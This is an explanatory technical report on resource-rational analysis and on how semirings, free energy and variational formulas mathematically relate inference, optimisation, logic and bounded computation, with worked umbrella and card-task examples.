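# Resource-rational analysis and the mathematics shared by inference, optimisation, logic and bounded computation

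## Rational analysis and the claim that four kinds of reasoning are related

Resource-rational analysis is a method in cognitive science that explains what a mind or a machine does as the best use of limited computation. It extends rational analysis, which the psychologist John R. Anderson introduced around 1990. Computational limits play only a small part in the older method. Both methods use probability theory to describe uncertain beliefs, optimisation to work out the best action, and logic to work out what follows from what is already known. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024), a roadmap for how neuroscience might help with AI safety, claims that these three kinds of reasoning and a fourth, reasoning about limited resources, are closely related mathematically, and that one programming language should let people mix them.

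### Anderson's method

Anderson came to rational analysis after fifteen years of work on cognitive architectures, which are theories of the mind's fixed machinery. Supporters of each architecture pointed to "signature" effects that their mechanisms explained especially well. Anderson, in *The Place of Cognitive Architectures in a Rational Analysis*, argued that these effects reveal very little about what is inside the head and a lot about the world people live in. If so, a theorist can start from the world. Anderson's book *The Adaptive Character of Thought* (1990) does this for memory, categorisation, causal inference and problem solving. The method has six steps:

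1. State precisely what the goals of the cognitive system are.
2. Build a formal model of the environment to which the system is adapted.
3. Assume as little as possible about computational costs.
4. Derive the behaviour that would be optimal given the first three steps.
5. Check that prediction against the experimental literature.
6. If the prediction is off, revise and repeat.

The steps rest on the assumption that cognition always works to make behaviour as well adapted as possible. Anderson treated this assumption as a hypothesis to be judged by its predictions. He did not base it on evolution, because evolution often fails to optimise.

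Memory shows how the steps work. The goal is to find the memories one needs without wasting effort on the others. Suppose a memory has probability *p* of being needed now, retrieving it when it is needed brings a gain *G*, and examining any memory takes effort *C*. Chater and Oaksford (1999), in *Ten years of the rational analysis of cognition*, give the simplest form of the resulting rule, which is to stop searching when *pG* < *C*. If *G* is 20 and *C* is 1, a well-designed memory system stops searching when *p* is below 5%.

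The difficult term is *p*, which depends on the environment. Anderson borrowed a statistical model of library loans, in which demand for a book depends on how often people have borrowed it and fades with time. Newspapers show a similar pattern. The chance that Saddam Hussein would appear in a *New York Times* headline fell as a power function of the number of days since his last mention, meaning that it was proportional to that number raised to a fixed negative power. Human forgetting follows roughly the same curve, and on this account a good memory should forget in this way, though psychologists still argue over whether the human curve is partly an artefact of averaging across people.

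A match between two curves could be luck. Chater and Oaksford report a more telling test, in which the experimenters controlled the environment. Participants memorised strings of digits and held them for 1 to 16 seconds, and the experimenters varied how often each delay ended in a recall test. The forgetting curves shifted partway towards the new pattern of demand.

Anderson credited the outlook to David Marr, a vision scientist who distinguished three levels at which one can study the brain. The computational level concerns what problem the system solves, the algorithmic level concerns the procedure and representations it uses to solve it, and the implementation level concerns how the physical brain carries that out. Marr's example was depth perception, which one understands by first asking how two flat images can contain enough information to recover a third dimension, and only then looking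 for the mechanism. Rational analysis extends this approach from vision to higher thought and stays almost entirely at the computational level.

Resource-rational analysis brings back the algorithmic level. *Is human cognition adaptive?* (Anderson, 1991) already described cognition as maximising expected gain minus a penalty for mental effort, but the memory model above represents all the mind's limits with the single number *C*. Some data suggest that this is too simple. In one recall experiment, elapsed time mattered more, relative to contextual cues, than it would in an ideal memory, and the experimenter attributed this to the processing machinery. Resource-rational analysis makes that machinery part of the problem. As Mineault and colleagues describe it, the analyst still specifies the problem and its ideal solution, but then adds the constraint that the system has limited computation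 and uses it as well as possible. The analyst therefore looks for the best procedure, which may be a shortcut that sometimes gives wrong answers.

### The four-mode claim

The claim is a single bullet point in section 5.3.2 of the roadmap, in a chapter by Bingham, Jara-Ettinger, Mackevicius, Mattar, Schroeder and Tavares. They are discussing probabilistic programming languages, in which a modeller writes a program containing random choices and the computer works out how likely each result is. They argue that a complete language for resource-rational modelling should offer similar constructs for "optimization, logic, and the use of limited computational or other resources", and that programmers should be able to interleave these with probabilistic inference. They write that these four modes of reasoning are "essential for performing rational analysis and are closely related mathematically".

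The sentence has one supporting citation, Belle and De Raedt (2016). *Semiring Programming* proposes a framework that expresses many standard AI problems with a single formula, using interchangeable operations for combining numbers. Its conclusion says the framework covers logical reasoning, probabilistic inference and optimisation. It does not list limited computation, and it leaves building actual solvers to future work. The citation therefore bears on only three of the six possible pairs among the four kinds of reasoning, and the three pairs that include limited computation need support from other work. This gap does not make the claim false, and the long roadmap in which it appears makes it only in passing, without trying to prove it.

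The word "essential" is easier to defend. In the selection task, a reasoning puzzle devised by the psychologist Peter Wason, participants see four cards showing A, K, 2 and 7. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Participants must choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that every card with an A has a 2 on its other side. Logically, only A and 7 could expose a violation. In the figures that Chater and Oaksford quote, 4% of people choose exactly those two, while 46% choose A and 2, and 33% choose A alone.

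Chater and Oaksford's own rational analysis treats the task as a choice of experiment. The participant begins undecided between two hypotheses, that the rule is true and that letters and numbers are unrelated. This is one bit of uncertainty, as in a fair coin toss. Probability theory gives the amount of uncertainty each card should remove on average. Suppose that 10% of cards have an A and 20% have a 2, whichever hypothesis is true. Turning the A then removes 0.61 bits on average, the 2 removes 0.15, the 7 removes 0.05 and the K removes 0.01. The 7 removes little because A's are rare, so there is almost certainly no A behind it. The optimisation is to turn the most informative cards first. Resources matter because each card takes effort to turn, and this determines how many to turn. The analysis therefore predicts the two most common answers, which are the A alone for a person willing to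 turn one card and the A and 2 for a person willing to turn two.

The model also predicted that people's choices would change when A's and 2's were no longer rare, and later experiments found that they do. Chater and Oaksford are reviewing their own theory, and rival probabilistic models exist. Still, this analysis seems hard to state without all four modes. A mathematical relation between two modes does not guarantee that they lead to the same choice, since using logic to choose among the four cards gives a different selection from using probability.

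### An umbrella and four questions

In *Scaling Optimization over Uncertainty via Compilation*, Cho, Gouwar and Holtzen (2025) use a smaller problem, which can be solved exactly, to introduce a programming language for decisions. There is a 10% chance of rain, and someone must decide whether to carry an umbrella. The payoffs, in arbitrary units of satisfaction, are as follows.

| | Rain (probability 0.1) | No rain (probability 0.9) | Expected utility |
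|---|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | 10 | −5 | −3.5 |
| No umbrella | −100 | 0 | −10 |

The problem has two variables, the weather and the umbrella, and each has two values. A complete assignment of values to the variables is a possible world, so there are four of them. A probability distribution gives every possible outcome a number, never negative, so that the numbers add up to 1; for the weather they are 0.1 and 0.9. The expected utility of a choice is its average payoff, with the probabilities as weights:

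- Umbrella: 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × (−5) = −3.5
- No umbrella: 0.1 × (−100) + 0.9 × 0 = −10

The optimisation question is *what is best?* Answering it requires an objective, the quantity to maximise. If the objective is expected utility, the best choice is to take the umbrella, which has an expected utility of −3.5. This answer is fairly robust, because the umbrella remains the better choice until the chance of rain drops below 1 in 23, or about 4.3%.

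The probability that the umbrella turns out to be a nuisance is 0.9. In those cases the person would have done better to leave it at home, but taking it is still the right decision. Questions about probability often involve conditioning, which means discarding every possible world that conflicts with an observation and rescaling the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1. If the person looks outside and sees rain, the dry worlds drop out and rain has probability 1. The expected utilities become 10 for taking the umbrella and −100 for leaving it.

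Logical questions are about what follows from a set of constraints, which are conditions that each possible world either meets or fails. The constraint that the person does not get wet rules out one of the four worlds, the one with rain and no umbrella. It doesn't follow that the person has an umbrella, because in one of the three remaining worlds it is not raining and the person has no umbrella. If we add the fact that it is raining, only one world is left, and the person has an umbrella in it, so the conclusion now follows. The payoffs and the chance of rain don't affect this answer.

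*What is worth computing?* Imagine a person who habitually dresses for the most likely weather. This takes no effort, but the person leaves the umbrella at home and gets an average utility of −10. Working out the two expected utilities leads to a choice that averages −3.5, so the calculation is worth doing if the effort reduces utility by less than 6.5 units. But the person cannot know the figure of 6.5 without first doing the calculation, so a theory of limited computation has to explain how anyone could sensibly decide whether to start.

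### Three things "related" can mean

"Closely related mathematically" could mean at least three different things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

The person stays dry in three of the four umbrella worlds. If each of those three has weight 1, combining the weights with "or" gives 1, meaning that staying dry is possible. Combining them with ordinary addition gives 3, the number of ways to stay dry. Belle and De Raedt relate their three concerns in this sense, by keeping the same algebra and changing only the operations. This lets a language designer use one notation for many questions, but the shared form does not make the questions equally easy to answer.

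One mode of reasoning can be a limiting case of another. Consider an agent that chooses at random but favours better options, with odds that grow exponentially with the gap in expected utility. A parameter called the inverse temperature sets how strongly it favours them. The odds on taking the umbrella are about 2 to 1 when the inverse temperature is 0.1 and about 665 to 1 when it is 1. In the limit, as the inverse temperature grows without bound, the agent maximises expected utility. A relation of this kind is exact only in the limit, so how well it describes a real system can depend heavily on how far from the limit the system operates.

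Two kinds of reasoning can be related by a reduction, which translates a problem of one kind into a problem of another kind whose solution answers the first. Cho and colleagues translate each umbrella policy into a logical formula about rain and rewards, and choose weights so that a weighted count of the worlds satisfying the formula gives the expected utility, which is −3.5 for taking the umbrella. The answer is exact, but weighted counting is very hard in general. They make it manageable by first compiling the formula into a more convenient form, which itself takes a lot of computation. The roadmap's chapter mentions a family of results that reduce higher-level tasks to probabilistic inference, and notes that people treat them as folk wisdom, "often cited but rarely examined or implemented". Any reduction needs to be examined because it may take extra computing time, produce a much larger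 problem or add an assumption.

The sections that follow test each pair of modes against all three senses.

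## How semirings give deciding, counting, inference and optimisation one formula

In the umbrella problem, replacing "or" with ordinary addition changed the question from whether the person can stay dry to how many ways there are to do it. Such a swap is safe only if the new operation obeys the same few rules as the old one. A semiring is a set of values with an addition and a multiplication that obey these rules. *Algebraic Model Counting* (Kimmig, Van den Broeck and De Raedt, 2012) uses semirings to give one formula for deciding whether any world meets a set of constraints, counting the worlds that do, computing probabilities and finding the best world.

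### The axioms and the formula

The addition, ⊕, and the multiplication, ⊗, need not be the ordinary ones. Eiter and Kiesel (2023), in *Semiring Reasoning Frameworks in AI and Their Computational Complexity*, list the axioms:

- Addition is associative and commutative, so grouping and order make no difference to a sum.
- Addition has a neutral element, the semiring's zero: *a* ⊕ zero = *a*.
- Multiplication is associative and has a neutral element, the semiring's one: *a* ⊗ one = one ⊗ *a* = *a*.
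- Multiplication distributes over addition: *a* ⊗ (*b* ⊕ *c*) = (*a* ⊗ *b*) ⊕ (*a* ⊗ *c*), and the same holds with *a* on the right.
- Zero annihilates: *a* ⊗ zero = zero ⊗ *a* = zero.

In a commutative semiring, the order of multiplication does not matter either, and every semiring below is commutative. The axioms do not require subtraction or division, so "or" can serve as addition even though *x* cannot be recovered from "true or *x*".

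Distributivity is the hardest axiom to satisfy. Suppose ⊕ is ordinary addition and ⊗ is the maximum. Then max(5, 1 + 1) is 5, but max(5, 1) + max(5, 1) is 10, so distributivity fails. It holds if ⊕ is the maximum and ⊗ is addition, because adding 5 to the larger of two numbers gives the same result as adding 5 to each and taking the larger sum. Belle and De Raedt leave both distributivity and annihilation out of their definition of a semiring, presumably by oversight, since the methods they build on need both.

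The formula takes a logical statement φ about true-or-false variables. A literal is a variable or its negation, and each literal has a weight from the semiring. The algebraic model count of φ is then:

> count(φ) = ⊕ over the worlds that satisfy φ, of ⊗ over the literals in each world, of the literal's weight

The formula multiplies the weights within each world that satisfies φ, then adds up the products. Five semirings cover most of the familiar questions. The last column gives the answers for a small example worked out below the table.

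| Semiring | Values | ⊕ | ⊗ | Zero, one | Question | "p or q" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | false (0), true (1) | or | and | 0, 1 | Does any world satisfy φ? | 1 |
| Counting | whole numbers from 0 | + | × | 0, 1 | How many worlds do? | 3 |
| Probability | real numbers from 0 | + | × | 0, 1 | What is their total weight? | 13 |
| Max-times | real numbers from 0 | max | × | 0, 1 | What does the heaviest one weigh? | 6 |
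| Tropical (min-plus) | real numbers and ∞ | min | + | ∞, 0 | What does the cheapest one cost? | 4 |

The example is Belle and De Raedt's. The statement is "p or q", and the weights are 1 for p, 2 for not-p, 3 for q and 4 for not-q. Four worlds are possible:

- p and q: 1 × 3 = 3
- p and not-q: 1 × 4 = 4
- not-p and q: 2 × 3 = 6
- not-p and not-q: 2 × 4 = 8, which violates the statement and drops out

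For the Boolean and counting questions, every weight is 1. 1 or 1 or 1 is 1, so the statement is satisfiable, and 1 + 1 + 1 is 3, so three worlds satisfy it. With the original weights, the sum 3 + 4 + 6 is 13 and the maximum is 6. This report adds the tropical row to their example. If the same four numbers are costs, the three surviving worlds have total costs of 4, 5 and 5. The minimum is 4, for the world where p and q are both true.

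Dividing the weights by their total turns them into probabilities. The worlds in which p is true weigh 3 + 4 = 7, so the probability of p given "p or q" is 7/13, about 54%. This takes two counts and a division, which happens outside the semiring. Replacing + with max in the same formula gives the weight of the heaviest single world, which is 6. That world is the most probable one, at 6/13, and p is false in it even though p is probably true.

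Max-times and min-plus are more closely related. They are isomorphic, meaning that they differ only in the names of their values. Aji and McEliece (1999), in *The Generalized Distributive Law*, note that taking negative logarithms turns max-times into min-plus, because logarithms turn products into sums and the minus sign turns the largest value into the smallest. With −log 1, −log 2, −log 3 and −log 4 as values, min-plus selects the same world as max-times.

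To calculate expected utility, Kimmig and colleagues include a semiring of pairs, in which the first number is a probability and the second can be a utility multiplied by that probability. Pairs add component by component, and (*a*, *b*) ⊗ (*c*, *d*) = (*ac*, *ad* + *bc*). For someone who takes the umbrella, rain has the label (0.1, 1), because 0.1 × 10 = 1, and no rain has the label (0.9, −4.5). These add up to (1, −3.5), whose second number is the expected utility of taking the umbrella. Without the umbrella, the labels are (0.1, −10) and (0.9, 0), which add up to (1, −10), so the expected utility is −10.

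Choosing between −3.5 and −10 requires taking a maximum after computing the sums. A semiring has only one addition, so the single formula does not cover questions that mix the two. *A Compositional Atlas for Algebraic Circuits* (Wang and Van den Broeck, 2024) handles these questions by combining several semiring operations.

### How the distributive law saves work

Listing every world is impractical for more than a few dozen variables, since each extra variable doubles the number of worlds. The distributive law often makes the listing unnecessary. In its ordinary form, *ab* + *ac* = *a*(*b* + *c*), it reduces three operations to two.

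The saving grows with the length of a chain. Suppose the weather on each of four days is wet or dry, and the weight of a four-day sequence is the product of three numbers: *f*, which depends on the weather on days 1 and 2, *g*, which depends on days 2 and 3, and *h*, which depends on days 3 and 4. (Extra variables can turn tables of such numbers into weights on literals.) Computing the weights of all 16 sequences takes 32 multiplications, and summing them takes 15 additions, so the direct method needs 47 operations.

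But *f* and *g* do not depend on day 4, so they can move outside the sum over day 4. Working backwards from the end of the chain:

1. For each kind of weather on day 3, add the two values of *h*. This takes 2 additions.
2. For each kind of weather on day 2, multiply each *g* by the matching result from step 1 and add. This takes 4 multiplications and 2 additions.
3. Do the same with *f* for each kind of weather on day 1, which takes another 6 operations.
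4. Add the two numbers that remain.

The total is 15 operations. For a chain of 20 days, the direct method needs about 20 million operations and the rearranged one needs 111.

The rearrangement uses only the semiring axioms, so the same 15 steps work in all five semirings. With "or" and "and", they show whether the rules permit any sequence. With + and ×, they give the total weight; with max and ×, the weight of the most probable sequence; and with min and +, the lowest cost. Aji and McEliece showed that engineers and AI researchers had been using this one method under many names. Its instances include probability propagation in Bayesian networks, the fast Fourier transform, and Viterbi's algorithm, which recovers the most likely message from a noisy signal. Little and Kayas (2021) give a formal way to derive dynamic programming algorithms, which store and reuse partial results. One such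 derivation is correct for every semiring.

The saving depends on the problem. There would be none if the weight of a sequence depended on all four days at once, because nothing could move outside the sum. Aji and McEliece's method guarantees exact answers only when the tables of weights fit together in a certain kind of tree. When the tables form loops, the method often works approximately, though theory only partly explained why at the time.

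### Knowledge compilation

Logical statements rarely come as simple chains. Knowledge compilation is the general way to find whatever structure they have. A program translates the statement once into a circuit of "and" and "or" nodes, and evaluating the circuit then answers the question.

Replacing "or" with + without doing the translation first can give the wrong answer. For "p or q" it gives 1 + 3 = 4, but the right answer is 13. One mistake is that the p branch leaves out the weights of q and the q branch leaves out the weights of p. Including them gives 1 × (3 + 4) for p and (1 + 2) × 3 for q, which add up to 16. That is still 3 too high, because both branches include the world in which p and q are both true.

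A correct circuit for the same statement is "(p and (q or not-q)) or (not-p and q)". Writing ⊕ for "or" and ⊗ for "and", and replacing each literal with its weight, gives (1 ⊗ (3 ⊕ 4)) ⊕ (2 ⊗ 3). In ordinary arithmetic this is 7 + 6 = 13. In max-times it is max(4, 6) = 6, and in min-plus it is min(4, 5) = 4. If every weight is 1, ordinary arithmetic gives 3, the number of satisfying assignments, and Boolean operations give 1, which means that the statement is satisfiable.

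The circuit works because negation applies only to single variables and because it has three further properties:

- Determinism: the branches of an "or" never hold in the same world, so no world counts twice.
- Smoothness: the branches of an "or" mention the same variables, so no weight goes missing.
- Decomposability: the branches of an "and" share no variables, so no weight enters a product twice.

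Kimmig and colleagues proved that evaluating any such circuit from the bottom up gives the correct count in every commutative semiring. They also worked out when a looser circuit is enough. If *a* ⊕ *a* = *a*, as with "or", max and min, counting a world twice doesn't change the result, so determinism is unnecessary. If the weights of each variable and its negation add up to the semiring's one, as probabilities do, smoothness is unnecessary. The looser circuits can be exponentially smaller, so a solver that builds the full circuit only to check whether a statement is satisfiable may do far more work than necessary. Eiter and Kiesel show that the difficulty of the underlying problem also varies with the semiring.

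Compilation is usually the step that takes the most computation, and the circuit can be very large, but the circuit can be reused. In *Semirings for Probabilistic and Neuro-Symbolic Logic Programming*, Derkinderen, Manhaeve and colleagues (2024) point out that one circuit can serve several queries or many sets of weights, and that each new evaluation takes time proportional to the circuit's size. An error in the circuit would corrupt every later answer, so *Certified Knowledge Compilation with Application to Formally Verified Model Counting* (2025) adds a check that the circuit is logically equivalent to the original statement. The check concerns only the logic, so it also covers other semirings, including one with max as its addition.

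### From constraints and parsing to neural networks

Several fields arrived at this algebra within a few years. In 1999 Bistarelli and colleagues used semirings to unify fuzzy, weighted and probabilistic constraint problems, and Goodman used them to parse sentences. Aji and McEliece drafted their paper that year, and they credit Shafer and Shenoy with a similar algorithm from 1990. In 2007 Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen introduced provenance semirings, which track the database records behind the answer to a query. In 2011 Kimmig, Van den Broeck and De Raedt attached semiring labels to the facts in a logic program, in a language called aProbLog, which was the starting point for Belle and De Raedt's framework.

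Algebraic model counting adds over possible worlds, while parsing and provenance add over derivations, the different ways of reaching a result. A small road network from Kimmig and colleagues shows the difference. One road runs directly from *s* to *t*, and two more connect them through *r*, so there are two routes. Each of the three roads can be open or closed, which makes eight worlds, and *s* and *t* are connected in five of them. If each road is open with probability 0.5, independently of the others, the probability of a connection is 5/8, or 0.625. Adding the probabilities of the two routes gives 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75, because it counts twice the world in which all three roads are open. For the shortest route, the two methods agree as long as closed roads add no length, because repeating a value does not change a minimum. So two systems that use the same semiring can give different answers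 if their sums range over different things.

Derkinderen and colleagues unify most of this work on logic programming using algebraic facts, which are facts with semiring labels. In their running example, the sky is cloudy with probability 0.25, the air is humid with probability 0.8 and the sprinkler is on with probability 0.5. Clouds and humidity together cause rain, and either rain or the sprinkler makes the grass wet. The grass is wet in five of the eight possible worlds, and their probabilities add up to 0.6. Replacing + with max gives 0.3, the probability of the most likely of these five worlds, in which the day is humid and cloudless and the sprinkler is on.

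A neural network can supply any of these labels. In a later version of the example, a network receives the temperature and air pressure and outputs the probability of cloud. The semiring of pairs from the umbrella calculation is used again, now with derivatives in second place, since its multiplication is the product rule of calculus. Evaluating the circuit then gives both the probability of wet grass and the effect of each parameter on it, so one can train the network on examples of wet and dry grass without data on which days were cloudy. Perhaps the best practical argument for the shared algebra is that a new semiring turned an existing method for inference into a method for learning without changing the compiler.

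### What semiring programming proves

The formula in algebraic model counting covers only true-or-false variables with weights on single literals. Belle and De Raedt's semiring programming also allows arithmetic in the logic and weights on whole worlds. In one of their examples, *x* and *y* are whole numbers from 1 to 10, the constraints are 3*x* ≤ 4 and 2*y* ≤ 5, and the goal is to maximise *xy*, which is the weight of each world. The constraints leave *x* = 1 and *y* = 1 or 2, so taking the maximum gives 2.

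The umbrella payoffs also need weights on whole worlds, unless one adds extra variables. Rain raises the payoff by 15 for someone with an umbrella and lowers it by 100 for someone without one, so no separate scores for the weather and the umbrella can add up to all four payoffs. Weights on whole worlds are more general, but they can lose the computational savings from the distributive law, which came from weights that split into parts.

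Theorem 14 of the 2016 paper covers satisfiability, counting, weighted counting, solving constraint problems and counting their solutions. For each, there is a logical theory, a semiring, a weight function and a formula whose count equals the solution. Read literally, this is a weak result, because a theory with a single world whose weight is the answer would satisfy it, and only someone who had already solved the problem could write that theory down. The worked examples are more convincing than the theorem because they translate a problem without solving it. One lists the corners and edges of a triangle and the rule that neighbouring corners must have different colours. With three colours, the count gives six valid colourings.

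Theorem 17 makes the corresponding claim for mathematical programs, which maximise or minimise a function of real-valued variables subject to inequalities. Here there are infinitely many worlds, so adding up their weights one at a time is impossible. Belle and De Raedt instead use a measure, which assigns a value to each set of worlds so that the value of a union of non-overlapping sets is the ⊕-sum of the sets' values.

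This works for probability. In their example, a program draws a number *X* uniformly between 0 and 1, flips a coin, and succeeds if *X* is above 0.6 and the coin shows 0. The successful worlds have length 0.4 and one coin outcome, giving 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. All possible worlds have length 1 and two coin outcomes, giving 1 × 2 = 2. The probability of success is therefore 0.4/2 = 0.2. Working systems exist for some problems of this kind. *Knowledge Compilation with Continuous Random Variables* (2018) extends algebraic model counting and its circuits to problems that mix logic with continuous quantities.

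Optimisation is a less convincing example. To minimise a function *f*, Belle and De Raedt let ⊕ be the infimum, which is the minimum wherever one exists, and define the measure of a set as the infimum of *f* over that set. The answer is then, by definition, the measure of the region that the constraints allow. A critic could fairly say that this only renames the problem, since evaluating the measure means doing the optimisation.

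On the whole the critic is right about Theorem 17. The finite case also rests on a definition, since "the maximum weight among the worlds" is just what "best world" means. But in the finite examples with weights on literals, the modeller supplies small pieces and the distributive law shows how to combine them with little computation. In the coin example, the modeller supplies the lengths of intervals and has to work out the rest. Theorem 17 has no smaller pieces, and it gives no method for finding the minimum and no measure of how hard that is. The rule for unions still holds, so the minimum over a region is the smaller of the minima over its two halves. Branch-and-bound solvers, which divide a region and discard the parts that cannot contain the best point, depend on this rule, but they also need a bound on each part, which the algebra does not provide.

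The printed definition also has a technical fault. It requires the empty set to have measure 0 and forbids negative measures. Adding the empty set to a region changes nothing, so the region's measure must equal the minimum of itself and 0, which is 0. Every minimum would therefore be 0. The definition is easy to repair by using ∞ as the neutral element, as the tropical semiring does, so that the empty set has measure ∞, and by allowing negative measures. The theorem then holds, but the 2020 journal version repeats the fault.

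In the journal version, Belle and De Raedt add to their three concerns from 2016 a fourth, non-standard models, which means selecting worlds by some rule other than ordinary truth. In answer set programming, for instance, certain facts may be true only if the program's rules support them. Limited computation, the fourth mode of reasoning, is still missing. Belle and De Raedt treat computation as an engineering problem. They concede that the broader framework loses the efficient circuits of algebraic model counting, and they propose a mixture of solvers without building one.

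Costs appear in one place, a robot-planning example where the weight of a plan is the total cost of its actions and movements, and taking the minimum gives the lowest-cost plan. So a weight can represent a resource that an agent spends in the world, such as fuel, but not the effort of evaluating the formula, because the count depends only on the worlds and their weights. For the four-day weather chain, for example, the method with 47 operations and the method with 15 return the same number.

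## Inference as optimisation, and planning as inference

Replacing + with max turns a question about total weight into one about the heaviest world. A continuous range of operations between the two connects probability with optimisation, and many methods for learning and planning work somewhere within it. Bayes' rule is the exact solution of an optimisation problem. Planning can also be recast as inference, but the usual method goes wrong when chance affects the outcome.

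### From summing to maximising

The three worlds that satisfy "p or q" have weights 3, 4 and 6. We can raise each weight to a power *k*, add the results, and take the *k*-th root to return to the original scale.

| *k* | Sum of *k*-th powers | *k*-th root of the sum | Heaviest world's share of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | – | 0.33 |
| 1 | 13 | 13 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 61 | 7.81 | 0.59 |
| 10 | about 61.6 million | 6.01 | 0.98 |
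| infinite (limit) | – | 6 | 1 |

At *k* = 0 every weight becomes 1, so the sum is the number of terms. At *k* = 1 it is the total weight. As *k* grows, the largest term makes up more of the sum, and the *k*th root of the sum falls towards the maximum weight, 6.

With *n* worlds, the root is at most *n*^(1/*k*) times the maximum. When *k* = 10, that factor is 1.12 for three worlds but almost 4 for a million. A value of *k* large enough to approximate the limit closely in a toy problem may therefore be too small in a large one.

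The same calculation is often written in logarithms. If *u* is the logarithm of a weight, the logarithm of the *k*-th root of the sum of *k*-th powers is (1/*k*) log Σ exp(*ku*), which programmers call log-sum-exp. As *k* grows, it approaches the largest *u*, with an error of at most (log *n*)/*k* for *n* weights.

For any finite *k* above 0, one can define a new addition in which *a* plus *b* is the *k*-th root of *a*^*k* + *b*^*k*. Together with ordinary multiplication it forms a semiring with the same structure as ordinary arithmetic, since raising every number to the power *k* turns one into the other. The algebra changes only in the limit as *k* goes to infinity, where it becomes max-times, which is the tropical semiring with its values renamed. Litvinov's *The Maslov dequantization, idempotent and tropical mathematics* describes tropical mathematics as the result of this limit. The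 limit is called dequantization because 1/*k* plays the role of Planck's constant, which goes to zero when quantum physics gives way to classical physics.

Answers can change long before the sum behaves much like a maximum. Squaring the weights lowers the probability of p from 54% to 25/61, or 41%, and p stops being more likely than not at a *k* of about 1.3.

### Free energy and the variational formula

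The inverse temperature β from the umbrella problem does the same work as *k*. It multiplies utilities, where *k* multiplied the logarithms of weights. To see what an agent with a finite β is optimising, one needs a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

> KL(*q*‖*p*) = sum over outcomes *x* of *q*(*x*) × log(*q*(*x*) / *p*(*x*))

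KL(*q*‖*p*) is zero when *q* and *p* are the same and positive otherwise. It is infinite if *q* gives some probability to an outcome that *p* rules out. It is asymmetric, so KL(*q*‖*p*) and KL(*p*‖*q*) usually differ.

Let *p* be the agent's default distribution over actions, before it considers their utilities *U*, and let *q* be the distribution it ends up using. The free energy of *q* is then:

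> *F*(*q*) = expected utility under *q* − KL(*q*‖*p*)/β

Physicists and statisticians usually reverse the sign of the objective and minimise it. The divergence penalises departures from the default, and in some theories of limited computation this penalty represents the effort of thinking.

The best *q* has a simple form, and the proof takes three steps:

1. Multiply each default probability by exp(β*U*) and call the total *Z*. Dividing by *Z* gives a proper distribution, *q*\* = *p* exp(β*U*)/*Z*.
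2. Take logarithms and rearrange. The utility of each action is *U* = (1/β) × [log(*q*\*/*p*) + log *Z*].
3. Substitute this into the free energy. The terms in log *p* cancel, leaving *F*(*q*) = (1/β) log *Z* − KL(*q*‖*q*\*)/β.

The first term on the right does not depend on *q*. The second is never positive and is zero only when *q* = *q*\*. So *q*\* is the unique best choice, and the maximum free energy is (1/β) log *Z*, which is again log-sum-exp with the default probabilities as weights.

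In the umbrella problem, suppose the default is to toss a fair coin, and let β be 0.1. The gap of 6.5 between the expected utilities gives odds of exp(0.65) in favour of the umbrella, so the agent takes it with probability 0.657. The agent's expected utility is then −5.73. Its divergence from the coin toss is 0.050, and dividing by β gives a penalty of 0.50. Subtracting this penalty from the expected utility gives a free energy of −6.23.

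| β | Probability of taking the umbrella | Free energy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (limit) | 0.5 | −6.75 |
| 0.1 | 0.657 | −6.23 |
| 1 | 0.998 | −4.19 |
| infinite (limit) | 1 | −3.5 |

At β = 0 the agent follows its default and gets the average of the two expected utilities. At infinite β the penalty disappears and it gets the higher of the two. At values in between, always taking the umbrella is not optimal by this measure. At β = 0.1, for example, that policy has a free energy of −10.43, which is worse than the coin toss, because the penalty for always making the same choice is so large.

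In economics, the maximum free energy is a certainty equivalent. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020) explains this as the guaranteed utility that would leave the agent indifferent between accepting it and facing the decision, with information costs included. An agent with β = 0.1 would accept a guaranteed utility of −6.23 in place of the umbrella decision. The formula also works for negative β. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) points out that the certainty equivalent then falls below the average towards the worst utility, which is −10 here. The single parameter β can therefore represent minimising, averaging or maximising utility.

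### Bayes' rule as the answer to an optimisation problem

The derivation does not depend on the outcomes being actions. They can also be hypotheses, with *p* as the prior, the probabilities before seeing the data. If β is 1 and the utility of each hypothesis is its log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability it gives to the data, then exp(β*U*) is the likelihood. The best *q* is therefore proportional to prior times likelihood, which is Bayes' rule.

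Suppose dark clouds appear on 80% of rainy mornings and 20% of dry ones, and the person sees dark clouds. Bayes' rule raises the probability of rain from 0.1 to 0.08/0.26, or about 0.31. The score is also highest at 0.31, where it is −1.35, the logarithm of 0.26, which is the overall probability of seeing dark clouds. Keeping the probability at 0.1 fits the observation poorly and scores −1.47. Raising it to 1 fits the observation well but moves far from the prior, and scores −2.53.

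Zellner (1988), in *Optimal Information Processing and Bayes's Theorem*, used this to argue for Bayes' rule. He treated inference as a process whose inputs are a prior and a likelihood, and whose outputs are a posterior (the updated distribution) and an overall probability of the data. He measured the information in each by the average of its logarithm, and looked for the posterior that minimises the difference between output and input information. Bayes' rule makes this difference zero, so in this sense it neither loses nor adds information.

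The statisticians who commented on the article were divided. Solomon Kullback noted that Zellner's criterion is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the candidate posterior and the Bayesian one, so the result follows immediately. José Bernardo doubted that an average log-likelihood measures information at all, asking "information about what?" He preferred a proof in which a person reports a distribution and receives a utility that rewards honest reporting. Zellner replied that his result had nothing to do with maximising utility.

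Kullback's shortcut makes the argument look weak as a justification of Bayes' rule. If the criterion is the distance from the Bayesian answer, anyone who doubts the rule can also doubt the criterion. The formula is more useful for showing what happens when its parts are changed. Zellner kept his longer proof because it still works when the prior and the data get unequal weights, in which case it gives a rule other than Bayes' rule.

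Knoblauch, Jewson and Damoulas developed this idea in *Generalized Variational Inference* (2019). Their method has three replaceable parts: a loss that measures how badly a hypothesis fits the data, a divergence from the prior, and a set of distributions to search. Replacing the negative log-likelihood with another loss makes it possible to form beliefs about a median, for example, without a full model of how the data arose. With KL divergence and a general loss, the solution is called a Gibbs posterior, and it has the same form as the soft umbrella choice. *Deep Bootstrap for Bayesian Inference* (2022) traces the optimisation view to 1975 papers by Csiszár and by Donsker and Varadhan.

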